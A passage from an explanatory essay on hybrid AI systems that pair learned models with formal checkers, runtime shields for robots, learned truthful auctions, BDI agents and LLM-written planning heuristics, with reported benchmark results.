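3. Other checkers test the rules, for example whether the hotel accepts a stay that short.
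4. If the itinerary fails, a controller sends the objections back to the model. In one example, the room broke its minimum-nights rule and a breakfast was not in the data.
5. The loop returns the first itinerary that passes every check, or gives up after ten rounds.

The table gives success rates for a single request to the model, followed by those for the full loop.

| Task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
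|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trips through several cities | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meetings around a city | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendar appointments | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

These models are two years old, so the gains matter more than the absolute scores. Some of the gain comes from having ten attempts, though without a checker nobody could tell which of the ten was right. The content of the feedback also helped, since GPT-4o mini did consistently worse on appointments when the controller's feedback left out why a time didn't work. Asking for several solutions in each round helped much more, raising its score after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%.

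As in planning, the checkers make the loop sound but not complete. On trips through ten cities, the loop raised Claude's score only from 8 to 15 out of 200. Gundawar and colleagues also didn't compare the loop with a constraint solver, a standard program for scheduling under fixed rules, so their experiment shows what happens without the checker but not whether the learned part was necessary once someone had written the rules as code.

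The same design has since produced important mathematics. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster on random inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the mathematics using a dial connected to on-off switches. One such dial shows

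*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃,

where each *x* is 1 if its switch is on and 0 if it is off. A switch's influence is the change in the reading when someone flips it, squared and averaged over all settings of the switches. Switch 4 always changes the reading by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Switch 3 has an influence of 0.01. Switch 1 changes the reading by 0.2 only when switch 2 is on, so its influence is 0.04 / 2 = 0.02.

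Under the conjecture, if a dial of this kind always reads between 0 and 1, its reading varies by a given amount, and each term involves at most *d* switches, then at least one switch must have an influence above a certain threshold. This threshold shrinks only as a fixed power of *d* and doesn't depend on the total number of switches. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can predict a quantum computer's answer to a yes-or-no question about most random inputs by reading the influential bits one after another.

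PSI's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of its run, and the proof assistant Lean accepted it. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He gives two reasons for believing it anyway: Lean had certified it, and human experts had gone through it and understood it.

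Those reasons address different risks. Lean rules out a faulty step in the proof, but people have to confirm that the statement in the Lean file is the conjecture they care about, and they have to interpret the result correctly. Aaronson reports that one computer scientist told 137,000 followers the result had killed the dream of quantum supremacy, although it doesn't affect the best-known quantum speedups, such as Shor's method for factoring numbers.

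Nobody outside PSI can tell how much its research system added. Aaronson doesn't know what role it played compared with the model. To find out, someone would have to run the same model with the same amount of computing and only Lean attached.

### Shields for two robots

A checker can reject an itinerary and wait for another, but a moving robot needs an action immediately. A runtime shield between the policy and the motors therefore lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones.

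Take robots A and B at either end of the one-lane corridor again, but make it three cells long and assume that neither can reverse. An engineer could build a shield for them like this:

1. The engineer writes a model of the possible moves. A robot outside can enter or wait, and a robot inside can advance or wait.
2. The engineer writes the specification. "The robots never collide" would be a poor choice, because both could enter, stop face to face and stay there forever without colliding. "Robots going opposite ways are never in the corridor together" is better.
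3. A program searches the model for joint actions that break the rule, or that lead to a state from which a later breach is unavoidable. Here it finds two cases: both robots enter at once, or one enters while the other is inside.
4. During operation, the learned policies choose the actions. If both choose to enter, the shield lets A in and makes B wait. If A is already inside, B has to wait until A leaves.

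Looking ahead matters more for heavy robots. If B needs a full step to stop, the shield must prevent it from approaching the entrance at speed while A is inside.

The guarantee holds even at the start of training, when the policies act almost at random, but it covers only the written rule. Both robots could wait outside forever without breaking that rule, so the policies still have to learn to make deliveries. A shield that always gave A's side priority could also keep B waiting indefinitely if A's company sent a steady stream of robots.

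ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, measured the effect of shielding on small grid maps. On one map with four agents, a standard learning method averaged about 207 collisions without a shield and none with a shield. The shielded agents earned similar rewards to the unshielded ones. But the researchers couldn't compute a single shield for more than two agents, because the number of joint situations grew too fast. For four agents, they gave each 3 × 3 block of the map its own shield.

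Shields can be very restrictive. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) compares several types by how safe they are and how many actions they allow. Among the results whose measured risk rounded to 0.000, the shields allowed between 16% and 99% of actions. An agent limited to 16% of its actions may be safe because it can do very little. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) adds that a shielded agent can become too cautious because it never experiences some situations.

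A shield can also improve performance. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to avoid an adversary while it learned a task. Without a shield, it never learned to avoid the adversary, and its reward stayed low. When a shield handled avoidance, the agent could focus on learning the task.

As with other proofs, the guarantee depends on the model, so it can fail on a wet floor. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) partly addresses this with a shield that estimates unknown quantities during operation and tracks how much of its permitted risk remains. Such a shield could estimate the floor's grip, but only if its designers had included grip in the model.

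### Auctions that a network designs

Multiagent theory can also supply the training objective. Suppose two people bid for a painting that is worth 10 to one and 7 to the other. In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins but pays the lower bid. If both bid their true values, the winner pays 7 and gains 3.

The auction is exactly truthful. As with the companies that bid for a delivery job, neither bidder can gain by lying, because a bidder's bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay. The person who values the painting at 7 could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10.

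If the winner paid their own bid instead, the seller would get 10 from honest bidders. But the person who values the painting at 10 would gain nothing by bidding honestly and nearly 3 by bidding just over 7, so their regret for bidding honestly is nearly 3.

A seller usually wants as much revenue as possible. The economist Roger Myerson worked out how to get it from a truthful auction of one item in 1981, but with several items the problem is much harder. When Paul Dütting and colleagues introduced RegretNet in 2017, nobody had a general formula even for two bidders and two items. RegretNet is a neural network that takes in all the bids and outputs who gets what and what each bidder pays. Training adjusts it to maximise

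revenue − Σ λᵢ *r*ᵢ − (ρ/2) Σ *r*ᵢ²,

where *r*ᵢ is bidder *i*'s average regret, and λᵢ and ρ set the size of the penalty. For each set of values, an inner search looks for the most profitable lie each bidder could tell.

In the painting example, if λ is 2 and we ignore the squared term, the second-price rule scores 7 − 0 = 7 and making the winner pay their own bid scores about 10 − 2 × 3 = 4, so training favours the second-price rule. If λ were 0.5, the scores would be 7 and about 8.5, and training would favour the rule that rewards lying. The procedure therefore raises λ while regret remains. With no penalty, the network would learn to charge everyone their full bid, and the predicted revenue would disappear once real bidders started to shade their bids.

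RegretNet's auctions are only approximately truthful. In a test with one bidder and two items, each worth between 0 and 1, its revenue was 0.554, while an exactly truthful auction can earn at most about 0.550. It exceeded that limit only because bidders could gain slightly by lying. The average gain found, called regret, was below 0.001, but an average of 0.001 could mean that one bidder in 500 can gain 0.5. The search for the best lie may also miss it, so the true regret could be higher. Researchers have used proofs about the network to bound the gain, but only for small auctions.

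Some successors are exactly truthful. GemNet, which Tonghan Wang, Yanchen Jiang and David Parkes introduced in 2024, uses everyone else's bids to set a menu of items and prices for each bidder, then gives them the option that is best according to their own bid. For the person who values the painting at 10, the menu might be "the painting for 7, or nothing". Lying can't change a bidder's own menu, so it can't get them a better option. After training, the system adjusts the prices so that two bidders never get the same item.

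The difference between exact and approximate truthfulness matters most when new bidders value things differently from the bidders in the training data. An exactly truthful auction may then earn less, but bidding honestly is still each bidder's best strategy. An approximately truthful auction can lose both revenue and its approximate truthfulness. Neither protects against collusion, since the person who values the painting at 7 could agree to bid zero in return for a share of the savings.

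### BDI agents with learned parts

In a hybrid BDI agent, learned parts turn sensor readings and requests into beliefs or goals, and the interpreter selects a plan. Suppose a network reports from the delivery robot's camera images a 30% chance that a pallet is blocking the corridor. An ordinary BDI agent must treat the corridor as either blocked or clear. If the programmer counts anything under 50% as clear, the robot carries on.

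This may be the wrong choice. If driving into a blocked corridor wastes ten minutes and the kitchen route takes two minutes longer, carrying on loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes on average. The robot should take the kitchen route whenever the chance of a blockage is above 20%, but the interpreter can't calculate this once the conversion has discarded the probability. The interpreter may still guarantee that a plan starts only when its conditions hold in the agent's beliefs, but those beliefs may be false.

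Agiollo and Omicini found 98 papers that combine machine learning with BDI agents or similar designs. Of these, 81 used learning to represent beliefs, to plan, or both. Only seven dealt with belief revision, and most of those converted sensor outputs into beliefs without resolving conflicts between those beliefs. None used learning for option generation, the step in which an agent works out which goals it could pursue. Agiollo and Omicini think this is partly because a language model could invent goals that make no sense.

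The count overstates how much people have built on BDI, because the survey includes many language-model agents whose makers never used the term, as long as some part of the agent resembles a belief or an intention. Half the papers use language models. Only 38 papers came with public code, and 31 of those describe language-model agents.

Some designs give the learned and formal parts separate jobs. In one from 2021, a decision tree suggests actions to an agent written in Jason, a belief-desire-intention (BDI) language, and the agent chooses between those suggestions and rules written by experts. Two designs from 2025 use a language model to turn a person's request into a goal, then select the plan using only symbolic methods.

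The survey covers how the parts fit together, which models researchers use and whether the code is available, but not whether the combined agents work better than plain BDI agents or plain learned ones. A useful experiment would compare a hybrid, the same hybrid without its learned parts, and the same language model without the BDI structure on the same tasks.

### Language models that write the algorithm

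A language model can also write a program that runs without it, as the coding agents did for warehouse robots. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models to write heuristics for a planner's search. For each kind of problem, they gave a model the PDDL description, two example tasks and heuristics for other puzzles, and it wrote 25 candidates in Python. They kept the candidate that did best on the training tasks.

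The planner tries only legal actions, so every plan it returns is valid, even if the heuristic is bad. A bad heuristic only makes the search slower. This makes planning a low-risk use for code that nobody has proved correct.

Heuristics written by DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of 720 test tasks. In the same planner, a widely used hand-designed heuristic solved 243, and search with no guidance solved 120. The best hand-designed heuristic in a much faster C++ planner solved 324. The test tasks were far larger than the training tasks, with up to 488 blocks compared with 29. The DeepSeek R1 heuristics did badly on tasks that involved planning how robots should paint a floor, solving 4 compared with 10 for the hand-designed heuristic. All the experiments cost about $7 in total.

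These heuristics can overestimate the remaining distance, so they can't guarantee the shortest plan. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) removed this limitation by having GPT-5.6 Sol write each heuristic together with a proof in Lean. The proof must show that the estimate is zero at every goal and that no single action lowers it by more than one. If a plan has five actions, the estimate can fall by at most five before it reaches zero, so it was at most five to begin with.

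The heuristic for running a lift is easy to follow. Let *W* be the number of passengers still waiting, *R* the number riding, and *F* the number of other floors where the lift must stop. The estimate is

2*W* + *R* + *F*.

Suppose the lift is on floor 1 with a passenger for floor 5, and another passenger is waiting on floor 3 to go to floor 5. The estimate is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The shortest plan also has five actions: go to 3, let the passenger in, go to 5, and let each of them out. (The lift can travel between any two floors in one action.)

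GPT-5.6 Sol produced accepted proofs for all 13 kinds of problem, averaging about $17 and 70 minutes each. The planner solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks, compared with 272 for Scorpion, the leading conventional planner for shortest plans, and 162 for the same program with no useful heuristic. One kind of problem, collecting tools and tightening nuts, accounts for 42 of the 76-task lead. Pereira and colleagues didn't run the same model without the proof requirement, so it is unknown how much the requirement weakened the heuristics.

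Language models can improve game-solving algorithms in a similar way. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly edits a program and keeps the versions that score best. They let it rewrite how counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) adds up regrets, chooses the next strategy and averages the results. They scored each version by the exploitability of its final strategies in four small games. In 15 of 18 games, the best new algorithm had the lowest exploitability of all the algorithms compared.

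Li and colleagues then removed its parts one at a time. The algorithm ignores the first 500 of its 1,000 rounds when it averages the strategies. Without this delay, exploitability on new games was typically about 100 times higher. Another part adjusts the calculation when regrets fluctuate a lot. Removing it made exploitability about seven times higher on the four training games but only about 7% higher on new ones. A simpler algorithm with just the three most important ideas was typically about a quarter less exploitable than the original on new games.

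The search had therefore overfitted to its training games, as a neural network might, but it produced readable code that people could examine part by part. The convergence theorem for ordinary CFR does not automatically cover these new rules. Users can instead calculate the exploitability of the resulting strategy if the game is small enough.

### Objections to hybrids

A hybrid can meet its specification and still do the task badly if the specification leaves something out, like the sorting program that could pass by returning an empty list. In the meeting-planning test, the goal was to see as many friends as possible, but the checker that Gundawar and colleagues describe tests only whether each meeting can take place. A schedule that includes two friends would pass even if there was time to see five. A planning heuristic that always returns zero never overestimates, so it would pass LeanPlan's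 proof check even though it would be useless.

LeanPlan deals with this by combining proofs with tests. In the tests, a candidate must solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion and explore fewer states on the tasks that both solve. In general, it is sensible for engineers to prove the properties that must never fail and measure the rest. Checkers can also be too strict. The original checker for calendar appointments accepted only one answer to each problem, although some problems had several correct answers, and Gundawar and colleagues had to change it.

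Translating a task into formal terms can be a bigger problem. If a user asks for a parcel to arrive "before lunch" and the model sets the deadline at 13:00 when the office eats at 12:00, even a perfect planner can schedule a late delivery and prove that it meets the 13:00 deadline. In *SokoBench* (2026), models wrote formal descriptions of box-pushing puzzles for a conventional planner. People had already written and verified the rules, so the models only had to describe each puzzle. A program checked whether each description was well formed, but such a check may miss a wall in the wrong place. The combined system was also considerably slower than the models alone.

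Researchers can measure these errors by keeping a correct description for comparison. In one setup from *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025), a model writes the formal problem and a planner solves it, but the plan counts only if it is also valid under a separate description that the researchers trust. Ordinary users have no such description, but the system can restate the formal version in English and ask them to confirm it, which would catch the wrong lunchtime.

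Language models can write the checkers too. Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write some, and after small repairs they worked as well as the originals. But if the same model writes both the plan and its checker, misunderstanding the request may put the same mistake in both. Stating assumptions explicitly helps, because a program can test them. LeanPlan's checks found an error in the planning competition's own training data, where one floor tile counted as empty even though a robot was on it.

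Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" suggests a further objection, that hand-built structure will hold systems back as models improve. A correct checker rejects only wrong answers, so it doesn't limit a better model. Lean, for example, didn't need to be redesigned for a model that could prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. But a shield that blocks safe actions does impose a limit, and so did LeanPlan's assumptions, which excluded three test tasks, including one that Scorpion solved.

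The 2024 results show no sign that stronger models benefited less from a checker. On calendar appointments, the loop removed 39% of GPT-4o mini's failures, 62% of GPT-4o's and 59% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Stronger models may be better at using the checker's objections. A model that almost never failed would gain little, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of 360 planning tasks unsolved in the comparison with conventional planners.

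### Where new multiagent theory is needed

Engineers can build many of these hybrids with existing tools, such as Lean, plan checkers and search algorithms. LeanPlan needed no new theory of how agents interact. A shield for one robot, or for a few robots with one owner, doesn't need one either, as long as someone can model their surroundings.

BDI hybrids need new theory, but most of it concerns problems within a single agent, such as how to combine uncertain observations with yes-or-no beliefs. Agiollo and Omicini add one multiagent problem, which is how agents can merge their beliefs without creating contradictions.

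Shielding many robots with different owners also requires each robot to know which actions are safe without seeing everything the others see, and the owners to agree on who gives way. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), agents with individual shields reached many of their targets without a collision. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a joint shield from contracts between agents.

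Learned auctions depend most directly on multiagent theory, because without it the network would have the wrong objective. Theorists still have to work out what to penalise when bidders collude, or when they meet every day and learn from earlier auctions. They also have to work out the right objective for some game-solving programs. One of AlphaEvolve's four training games was three-player poker, where even an equilibrium strategy doesn't protect a player against the other two, and finding an equilibrium faster won't change that.
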